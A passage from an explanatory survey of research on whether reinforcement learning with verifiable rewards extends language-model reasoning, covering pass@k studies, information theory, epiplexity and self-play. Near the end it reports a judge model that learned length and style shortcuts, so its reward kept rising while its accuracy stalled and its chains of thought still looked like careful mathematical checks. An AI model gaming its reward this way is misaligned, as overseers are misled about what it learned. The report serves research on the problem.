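The run that Yue and colleagues followed lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. A model may need longer training to discover anything new. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued this in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They took a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model already distilled from R1 and trained it for an unusually long time on mathematics and other subjects. To keep its attempts varied, they loosened the clipping limit, left out questions that gave no learning signal, and periodically updated the reference copy that the model was kept close to.

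Liu and colleagues argued that base models match RLVR-trained models mainly in specialised areas where their earlier training was thorough, and that RLVR can substantially extend a model's reasoning in other areas. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the wider dispute unresolved and includes the argument that new solutions require both unfamiliar tasks and enough training time.

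In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models with far more attempts, allowing 4,096 or 8,192 per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. They compared averages and also recorded which problems each model solved at least once. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against it.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
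|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B (version 2), mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL 1.5B (version 2), other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every trained model in the table lost more problems than it gained. Some of the gains and losses must be chance. If a base model and its trained version each solve a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model will solve it in 4,096 attempts, and the same chance that only the base model will. But this kind of chance is equally likely to produce a gain or a loss, so it can't explain why ProRL lost 175 problems and gained only 48.

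The totals exaggerate how far losses outweighed gains, because ProRL's starting model had more problems to lose than to gain. It had solved 2,563 problems and missed 841. After training, the model failed on 6.8% of the problems it had solved before and solved 5.7% of those it had missed. On this measure, the model gained the ability to solve some problems and lost it for others, and the total fell because the starting model could already solve most of the benchmark.

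Results also varied between tasks. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and ProRL both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other puzzle types, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. These three types are the best support here for the claim that long training can extend what a model can do, though the starting model could still catch up with more attempts.

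### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. Suppose a model gets one of eight training attempts right, and this matches its true success rate. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it can make the model worse at other problems.

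Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems. From the fifth pass to the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that the base model had solved were no longer solved after training.

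They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's level, even though there were no successes to reinforce. The updates could only make the failed attempts less likely, which presumably made other approaches more likely. GRPO as described earlier would get no training signal from such problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses are mostly on problems the base model rarely solves. It sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and argues that during training the model can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one. The model is fairly unlikely to lose the ability to solve problems it often solved before training, and it had little ability to lose on problems it never solved.

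Researchers disagree about when any expansion happens. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. Chen and colleagues instead saw new problems become solvable early and large losses later. Wu and colleagues also found that gains could be temporary. Scores on two benchmarks rose partway through a run but finished below where they started. The choice of training problems may matter more than the length of the run. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RLVR sometimes raised pass@256 and sometimes lowered it, ending slightly below the base model on average. A version that chose problems near the edge of the model's ability reportedly did better.

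### Larger models

There is much less evidence about large models. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in models with up to 72 billion weights. They also say their conclusion held in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a June 2025 model that the French company Mistral trained with RLVR and without distillation. They call this model "near-frontier" but give no figures for the test. Their summary is more cautious than the paper's strongest statements. They write that current open-source RLVR "may not yet" have produced a discovery comparable to AlphaGo's, and they expect that larger models, better exploration and more varied tasks could change this.

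*LUMOS* (2026) compares RLVR with fine-tuning on worked examples and finds that RLVR's advantage narrows considerably at 32 billion weights. The paper suggests that RLVR builds reasoning ability in smaller models but mainly improves sampling efficiency in larger ones. That may be right, but the gap could also have narrowed because fine-tuning on worked examples works better in larger models.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion roughly compared two commercial models, GPT-4 and o1, by the length of task each could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. With one attempt, GPT-4 managed tasks of about 5 minutes and o1 about 39 minutes, a ratio of 7.8. With eight attempts, the figures were 24 and 151 minutes, a ratio of 6.3, so more attempts closed little of the gap. The commenter called this a quick check. It can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because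 GPT-4 is not known to be o1's base model, and eight attempts are too few to test a claim about hundreds of attempts.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Pass@k measures the results of training but not how the solutions changed. Zhang and colleagues studied this by making small edits to a base model's text as the model generated it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without first showing it worked examples, and tested the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and they measured how much of this 9.3-point gain each edit could recover.

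The first experiment used no training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) had proposed power sampling, which picks whole texts in proportion to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability that the base model gives to a text. With $\alpha=4$, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. A computer can't list every possible text, so the method writes a draft in blocks and repeatedly proposes changes, accepting or rejecting each one so that the results approach these proportions. It never checks whether an answer is correct, so it strengthens whatever the base model already favours, right or wrong, while RLVR strengthens attempts that the verifier accepts.

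According to Zhang and colleagues, Karan and Du reported that power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 9.6%. Always choosing the most likely next token, a much simpler method, scored 13.3% on the 2025 problems. On the 2022 to 2024 problems combined, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of responses that never gave a final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the token limit may have held it back.

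In the second experiment, the base model and the trained model read the same unfinished solution at every step. If they had the same first choice for the next token, the base model sampled the token as usual. If their first choices differed, the trained model supplied its first choice instead. This happened at about 4% of positions, so the base model wrote the other 96%.

This mixture reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain, though the 95% interval is wide, from 77% to 109%. Results were similar on MATH-500, where the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for two Qwen models and a Llama model.

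All 1,920 mixed solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to start with "Alright" and gave it no other help.

| How the solutions were written | Pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
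| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The single word "Alright" probably has such a large effect because it leads the base model towards the parts of its training text where someone works through a problem slowly. But the 35% figure is imprecise. Forcing "Alright, I", which follows the trained model's opening even more closely, gave a score of only 11.6%, or 17% of the gain. The base model's score also varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% in separate runs.

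The later choices added 5.2 points beyond the effect of the opening, more than half of the total gain. The third row of the table shows that sampling less randomly at the same positions was not enough, because it mattered which token was chosen.

Zhang and colleagues also could not reproduce the effect by forcing the base model to write "Wait" more often. The trained model wrote the word about 5.7 times per solution, and the base model 0.3 times. A rule that forced "Wait" at plausible places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 solutions with six or more forced insertions were wrong. But in one successful solution that combined text from both models, the trained model's "Wait" came just after the base model had added 404 and 405, and led to a check for double-counting. Pause and opening words made up only 2.6% of the replacements they examined, while about three quarters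 were ordinary changes of wording.

This fits *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025), which argues that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. Zhang and colleagues' failed rules show that timing matters, but the researchers didn't test this idea on its own. They suggest doing so by borrowing only the trained model's reflective words and comparing the result with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

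### Small changes in tokens and large changes in ability

The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the mixed solutions, but these solutions were very different from the ones it would have written alone. Each token borrowed from the trained model became part of the text that the base model continued. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The small share of borrowed tokens therefore doesn't show that training taught the model little.

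In a solution of that length, 4% is about 250 choices. Most may only change the wording, and nobody has measured how many affect the answer. But even ten that affect it could matter a lot, because improvements at each step multiply over the solution, as in the earlier ten-step example.

The mixture also did well when Zhang and colleagues allowed many attempts per problem. The table gives pass@k results from a separate, larger run on the same 120 problems.

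| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base and trained models followed Yue and colleagues' pattern, with the base model catching up at 256 attempts. The mixture was almost as accurate as the trained model and solved more problems than either model, although its lead over the base model was small enough to be chance. Qwen3-8B gave a similar result. Choosing a model at random for each whole attempt, mostly the trained one, did not help, solving 61.5% of problems with 256 attempts. The trained model's choices are therefore useful even where its range of solutions has narrowed, and its pass@256 understates what it learned. But the mixture runs both models at every token, so its success doesn't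 show that either model could have found the extra solutions alone.

Whether a trained model solves problems that its base model cannot depends on how many attempts the base model gets. On most problems in these experiments, training made rare successes common. It only occasionally produced a success where thousands of earlier attempts had found none. But rare successes are of little use to someone without an answer key to identify them. When Zhang and colleagues took the most frequent answer among 16 attempts per problem, the base model got 20 of the 120 AIME problems right and the trained model got 31.

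## Where new information comes from when a model learns from its own output

In RLVR, a model learns from attempts it wrote itself. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no processing of a text can add information about the things the text describes, so it seems to rule out learning anything new this way. One reply is that a verifier brings in information from outside the model. Another is that the theorem doesn't account for the work of reasoning, which can turn something a text only implies into something a reader knows.

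### The data processing inequality

Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ a text about it, and $Y$ anything that a person or computer makes from $X$ without consulting $W$ again. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The inequality is

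$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

The proof counts the information that $X$ and $Y$ jointly carry about $W$ in two ways:

$$I(X;W) + I(Y;W \mid X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W \mid Y).$$

The term $I(Y;W \mid X)$ is the information $Y$ adds about $W$ when $X is already known. It is zero because $Y$ comes from $X$ alone. The last term can't be negative, so $I(Y;W)$ can't exceed $I(X;W)$.

Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A second person passes the report on but reverses it 10% of the time. The retold version is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would keep all 0.53 bits, and no editing, calculation or added randomness could increase that amount.

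A language model's weights come from its training text, the model's own text comes from those weights, and the next version of the model comes from that text. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply the inequality to each step of this chain in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. If nothing else enters the chain, each version holds at most as much information about the world as the one before, and in practice usually less, because the samples are finite and training is imperfect.

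In an example from their own work, they trained a model to judge answers against requirements it had to infer from a conversation, using its earlier verdicts as training data. The model accepted fewer answers in each round and ended up rejecting nearly all of them, although the answers stayed the same.

But the inequality limits information, and a model can get better scores without gaining any. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives various wrong answers otherwise. If it learns to always give its most common answer, which its weights already favoured, it will be right every time. Majority voting raised R1-Zero's AIME score in much the same way, without changing its weights. This kind of sharpening is therefore compatible with the inequality, even without a verifier. The inequality is a problem only for the claim that a model learns something its weights did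 not already contain.

### What a verifier adds

The inequality applies only if the model's training uses nothing except $X$ and text derived from it. Li and colleagues point out that RLVR also uses a signal $S$, such as the verdict of an answer key or a set of unit tests. If $Z$ stands for the trained weights, the limit becomes

$$I(Z;W) \le I(X;W) + I(S;W \mid X).$$

The last term is the information that the signal carries about $W$ beyond what the text already contained. Li and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data can increase a model's information about the world only if this term is positive. They call a training loop "information-open" if it meets this condition and "information-closed" otherwise. The same reasoning applies to each round of training, with the current weights in place of $X$. As the model absorbs the information in the signal, the room for further improvement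 shrinks.

Silver and Sutton's cake example is an easy case because the taster's report contains information that writing more recipes could not supply. Random sampling helps by producing different recipes to try, but it provides no information about which ones are good.

The signal also has to stay independent of the model. The judge that learned from its own verdicts did not, because its standards changed along with its weights. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed judge can keep adding information to the loop even if it is imperfect, because its random errors tend to cancel out over many updates. The model does learn the judge's consistent errors, because these don't cancel out.

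The criterion sets an upper limit on what a model can learn, so it can't predict how much a particular model will learn. Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative. For instance, it doesn't give the number of examples a training method needs, and it takes the verifier's quality as given.

### How much a pass or fail can carry

A verdict that is either pass or fail carries at most one bit. If a fraction $p$ of attempts pass, the average verdict carries at most

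$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a 25% success rate, this is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits.

| Success rate | Most a verdict can carry |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |

When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, most verdicts are failures, which are expected and so provide little information. A pass is very informative, but passes are so rare that the average information per verdict is low.

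These figures measure how much a verdict reveals about the model's own attempt. A verdict can't reveal more than that about the world, and it often reveals less. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Leaving aside the format reward, the verdicts could have carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, even if the model's chance of success had been the ideal 50% on every problem. Repeated attempts at the same problem are also checked against the same answer. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so the answer key provides just under 10 bits per problem, however many times the verifier uses it.

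RLVR is therefore a poor way to teach a model a large body of facts. But a few bits can be valuable if they change which of its existing habits the model relies on. Li and colleagues argue that teaching correctness is efficient because it leaves out irrelevant detail. If a problem has 1,000 equally good solutions, picking one takes about 10 bits, none of which make the solution more correct. A model that imitates a worked solution learns its wording along with its reasoning, while RLVR rewards all 1,000 solutions equally.

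A judge model that learned only whether answers to mathematics problems were correct also worked on programming, logic and general reasoning, and it did better than judges trained with subject-specific rewards. However, this comparison leaves out a major advantage of worked solutions, which can show a model steps it would almost never have sampled. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because of those extra steps.

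### What is implied and what is known

The criterion works poorly for mathematics. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a reasoner with unlimited time would learn nothing new from an answer key. The same is true of a proof checker. Lean's rules are public, and if a model's training text includes them, the model already has both the proof and the rules, which together determine the verdict. The term $I(S;W \mid X)$ is then zero, which makes the loop closed, although Li and colleagues list proof checkers among the signals that open one. The Python interpreter in the Absolute Zero Reasoner and the rules of chess in AlphaZero raise the same difficulty.

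The difficulty arises because Shannon's theory, which defines information in this way, puts no limit on how much a reasoner can calculate. A reasoner with limited computation can know a set of premises without knowing what follows from them. For example, an odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so two odd numbers can be written as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$. Their sum is $2(a+b+1)$, which is even. The definition implies this, but someone who knows the definition and hasn't done the algebra might not know it.

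In this example, the conclusion follows from the premises in one line of algebra. Erdős's problem 1 was open from 1931 until 2026, when Astra disproved the conjecture. The axioms had always implied that the conjecture was false, so the disproof added zero bits of information in Shannon's sense, but no mathematician could have used the result in 2025.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of information around this gap. One of its starting points is the pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long string of bits that looks random. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, Shannon's measure gives the string at most 256 bits of information. But without the seed, nobody with realistic computing power can tell a good generator's output from a million coin tosses, so to such an observer the string contains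 about a million bits.

For a limited observer, a deterministic program can therefore create information, but here the information is useless because there is no pattern to learn. Finzi and colleagues needed a measure that separates learnable structure from apparent randomness.

### Epiplexity

Epiplexity is their measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit $T$. One way to send someone the data is to send a program first, followed by whatever details it fails to predict. The best program, $P^*$, makes the total message as short as possible on average:

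$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed for the details. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, $|P^*|$. The bits left over for the details are the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A 10-bit program that treats both sides as equally likely leaves 1,000 bits needed to specify the tosses, for a total of 1,010. A 30-bit program that includes the 90% figure leaves 469, for a total of 499. If no program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 30 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469 bits. Tosses of a fair coin would have a time-bounded entropy of nearly 1,000 bits and almost no epiplexity, while an endlessly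 repeated pattern would have little of either.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information the networks absorb. Their simpler method uses the loss, which is the number of bits it takes to encode each new token with the network. They subtract the final loss from the loss on each token during training, then add up the differences. If the loss on four successive blocks of 1,000 tokens is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits per token, the estimate is (3 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 1,000 = 4,000 bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and also low for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

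This method gives only a rough estimate. A more rigorous one trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher and adds up how far apart their predictions are, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method usually gives a figure several times higher, though the two tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, with a rule that sets a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

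| Rule | What it produces | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A repeating pattern | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparent disorder | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Patterns that move and collide | Medium | High |

The three programs are almost identical and take the same time to run, but only rule 54 gives a model much to learn. In a related test, some models could write out intermediate rows, much as a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps. With enough computing power, these models appeared to learn how to apply rule 54 step by step, and the epiplexity of the data dropped sharply. The other models lacked the computing power to run the whole simulation, so they had to learn how the moving patterns behave. Epiplexity therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

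AlphaZero is one of the puzzles that motivated Finzi and colleagues' work. The rules of chess and the training algorithm make a short program, and everything AlphaZero learned came from running it. If information is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a result, the trained network contains little more information than that program. Yet its weights take up megabytes and encode openings, tactics and judgements of positions. They argue that, for anyone with limited computing power, having the algorithm is different from having the result of thousands of hours of computing. A beginner who has just learned the rules can't play like AlphaZero, even though the rules already determine the best move.

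The same reasoning challenges the ceiling claim for pretraining, even without self-training, because predicting a text can require a skill that its author did not use in writing it. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues also tested an artificial version, in which they generated sequences from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the models. The models learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequences, which the program that generated the sequences never had to do.

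### Why self-play stalls

Even if computation can create learnable structure, most systems in which a model sets its own problems stop improving after a few rounds. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They distinguish a proposer that sets tasks, a solver that attempts them, and a verifier that marks the results. When one model plays all three roles, every task, solution and mark comes from the same weights, so together they contain no new Shannon information.

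The proposer and solver can still learn from each other because some tasks are easier in one direction than the other. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner's abduction tasks, for example, running a program on an input gives the output immediately, but finding an input that produces a given output takes some searching. The proposer can therefore easily set a problem that the solver finds hard, and the solver may learn a general method by working on it.

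A task's difficulty has to suit the solver, because a task that is far too hard looks like noise. If the solver improves and the proposer doesn't, the tasks become trivial. According to Liu and colleagues, the Absolute Zero Reasoner tended to invent programs that return their input. Other systems peaked early and then got worse.

Liu and colleagues recommend passing the solver's improvements back to the proposer and the verifier, and giving the model more weights or longer reasoning as the tasks grow richer. They also think a system should seek outside material, such as documents, because in their view any system with a fixed dataset, or none, is limited by the finite information it started with.

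### Self-play without any training text

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much structure computation alone can supply. The system started with two randomly initialized networks, whereas the Absolute Zero Reasoner started with a pretrained model.

1. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language. Any string of instructions is a valid program, and in principle the language can express any computation.
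2. A computer runs the programs, some of which also read random input. Each produces a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, as in ordinary pretraining.
4. The generator receives a reward for programs that suit the learner's current ability, and reinforcement learning makes similar programs more likely.

The reward was the hard part to design, because rewarding sequences that the learner finds difficult would encourage the generator to add random bytes, which are always difficult and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare the learner's current weights with its weights from halfway through its training so far. A program scores well if learning from its output would move the weights along the same line as this longer-term change.

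Suppose the learner has only two weights, and the first has changed by 3 while the second has stayed the same. Each program's output has a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the learner's loss on that output. Ignoring a scaling factor, a gradient of (2, 0) gives a reward of 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6. A gradient of (0, 2) gives zero, and so does (0, 0), which a fully mastered sequence would produce. The idea is that weight changes from learning real patterns build up over time, while those from noise do not. Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after comparing several in small experiments.

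They then tested the learner on real data that it had never trained on. Its loss fell steadily as they spent more computing power $C$ on self-play, following the formula

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly the loss approaches a floor, $E$. When $\alpha$ is 0.123, using ten times as much computing power reduces the remaining distance to the floor by about 25%.

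| Test data | Exponent from self-play | Published exponents for direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Small colour images | 0.066 or 0.145, depending on byte order | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

Cowsik and colleagues describe the exponents as broadly similar to those from direct training, except for DNA. They suggest that much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining may come from general patterns such as copying, nesting and repetition, which computation can supply without human text.

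The exponents are weaker evidence than the falling losses. They don't show how low the floor is, and a learner with no facts about the world should have a higher floor than one trained on real data. A large exponent for DNA could just mean that the learner soon reached the limit of what it could predict. The fits also look unstable, since the two byte orders for the same images performed about equally well but gave exponents that differ by a factor of two.

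A comparison with a fixed source of programs is more persuasive. Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on programs made of randomly drawn instructions in the same language. These learners improved much more slowly, even though random drawing could produce any program the generator could write. The generator had produced a program for powers of three by round 256 and one for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. The researchers found neither among 164 million randomly drawn programs, and they estimated that each would take more than 53,000 rounds to appear. Neither source contained information about the real world, so the difference came from how well each directed the computing power.

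Another comparison used sequences generated from artificial grammars, which imitate the nested structure of language. These sequences did better than self-play on text and computer code but worse on images, music and speech. Knowing something about the target domain still helped, at least at this scale.

Self-play also shortened later training on real data. A network with 24.4 million weights needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training when it started from the self-play weights and 588 million when it started from random weights. For recorded sounds, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. The final losses differed much less, however, and the token counts leave out the computing power spent on self-play.

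All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, far fewer than the open models in earlier sections. The training was also not completely free of natural data, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring performance on web text and DNA. A self-play learner also could not know a contingent fact such as the capital of Bhutan, since no program in its training had any connection to Bhutan.

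Liu and colleagues expect this kind of self-play to stall eventually, but it is unclear whether it would. The supply of possible programs is endless, so there may always be more structure to find. But a small network can learn only so much of it, and the longest runs ended at about 34 billion tokens.

### Structure that is false or useless

Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, whether or not that structure is true. Astronomers once calculated tables of planetary positions from Ptolemy's theory that the planets circle the Earth. A model could learn a lot of structure from those tables, and epiplexity would count all of it, including the parts that are wrong.

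Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the structure may also be irrelevant to a given task. They trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the final position first made the moves harder to predict and gave the data higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had seen this order were better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at chess puzzles.

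Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether high-epiplexity data make better training material. They trained a separate model on each of five text collections, and the models trained on higher-epiplexity collections tended to score better on other language tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five collections, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in twenty.

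The researchers then used epiplexity to guide a model's writing. One copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, generated text, and a second copy trained on it. They rewarded the first copy based on a rough estimate of how much its text increased the epiplexity of the second copy's training data. Both copies started with GPT-2's pretrained weights, and no verifier checked the text. Afterward, the researchers gave the second copy ordinary training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

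| Extra training before GLUE | Average GLUE score | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 24.7 |
| Text from an unchanged GPT-2 | 76.0 | 26.6 |
| Text from the epiplexity-guided GPT-2 | 76.7 | 27.4 |

Most of the improvement came from training on GPT-2's own text, and the epiplexity reward added only 0.7 points. A single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, accounted for most of the gain in both cases, and its score without extra training varied widely between runs. The extra training also made GPT-2 worse at predicting real text.

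When Su and colleagues repeated the experiment from random weights, the guided training made essentially no difference to the GLUE score. Cowsik and colleagues did get a model to learn something useful from random weights, possibly because their generator wrote programs for a computer to run, so each sequence included the results of calculations that the generator had not performed itself. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the generator could supply only text it could write directly.

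A verifier can connect what a model learns to the truth, but it can also introduce biases of its own. Li and colleagues trained a judge to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. By accident, the correct examples all came from Google's Gemini models, which wrote at length, and the incorrect ones from Xiaomi's MiMo models, which wrote tersely. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its chains of thought still looked like careful checks of the mathematics. The problem disappeared once the researchers rebalanced the examples so that length and style no longer indicated which solutions were correct.

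## What still has to come from human-written data

What a model trained on its own reasoning still needs from people depends on whether it is learning facts, methods or results.

A contingent fact, such as a date or a measured value, is one that nobody can derive by reasoning alone. For example, the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington in 2018. Logic doesn't rule out 2019, so a model that has never come across the date can't work it out, however long it reasons. It may derive one contingent fact from others, like an age from two dates, but it needs recorded facts to start from. The record doesn't have to come from a person, since a thermometer can record a temperature, but language models get most of their facts from human-written text.

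A model can use reasoning to work out a result that follows from what it already has. Perhaps nobody has ever written down the product of 4,817 and 293, but a model can multiply 4,817 by 300 to get 1,445,100, then subtract 7 × 4,817, which is 33,719, to get 1,411,381. Reasoning alone is enough here because the question and the rules of arithmetic determine the answer.

It is harder to tell whether a method, such as rounding up and then correcting, comes from human-written data, because a learner could discover it by trial and error or copy it from a textbook. Experiments are needed to determine which happens in practice.

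### Recalling stored facts

Reasoning can't supply a date that the model never learned, but it can help the model recall one that it stored during pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but fails to produce. The study tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including open models, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

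In the test for whether a model had stored a fact, the model saw the Wikipedia passage up to the word before the answer, then either continued it or answered a question about the missing part. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either task were right. The test for whether a fact counted as known was harder. The model got four questions without the passage and had to be right more than half the time on all four. Two asked for the fact in the order Wikipedia gives it, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed the order and asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

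GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning let the models built to reason recall 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, but only 5% to 20% of those that had failed the storage test. Some of these may have been stored after all.

Reasoning helped most with rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, slightly less than the 99.5% it had stored from the most-visited fifth. But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. The storage figures would likely be lower for facts from more obscure sources, because Wikipedia is probably among the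 most thoroughly learned parts of any model's training text.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. On two sets of 1,000 factual questions, the models solved more with reasoning on at every number of attempts up to 100. The gap often widened with more attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found the opposite when they compared base and trained models on mathematics. But Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of writing a chain of thought in a finished model, while Yue and colleagues measured the effect of training.

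Few of the questions needed more than one step, so breaking a problem into parts can't explain much of the gain. Gekhman and colleagues found two other causes, the first of which is extra computation. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered. On the first set, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to fall.

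The second cause is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning turned off when it was given the facts it had listed, minus any statement that gave away the answer. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

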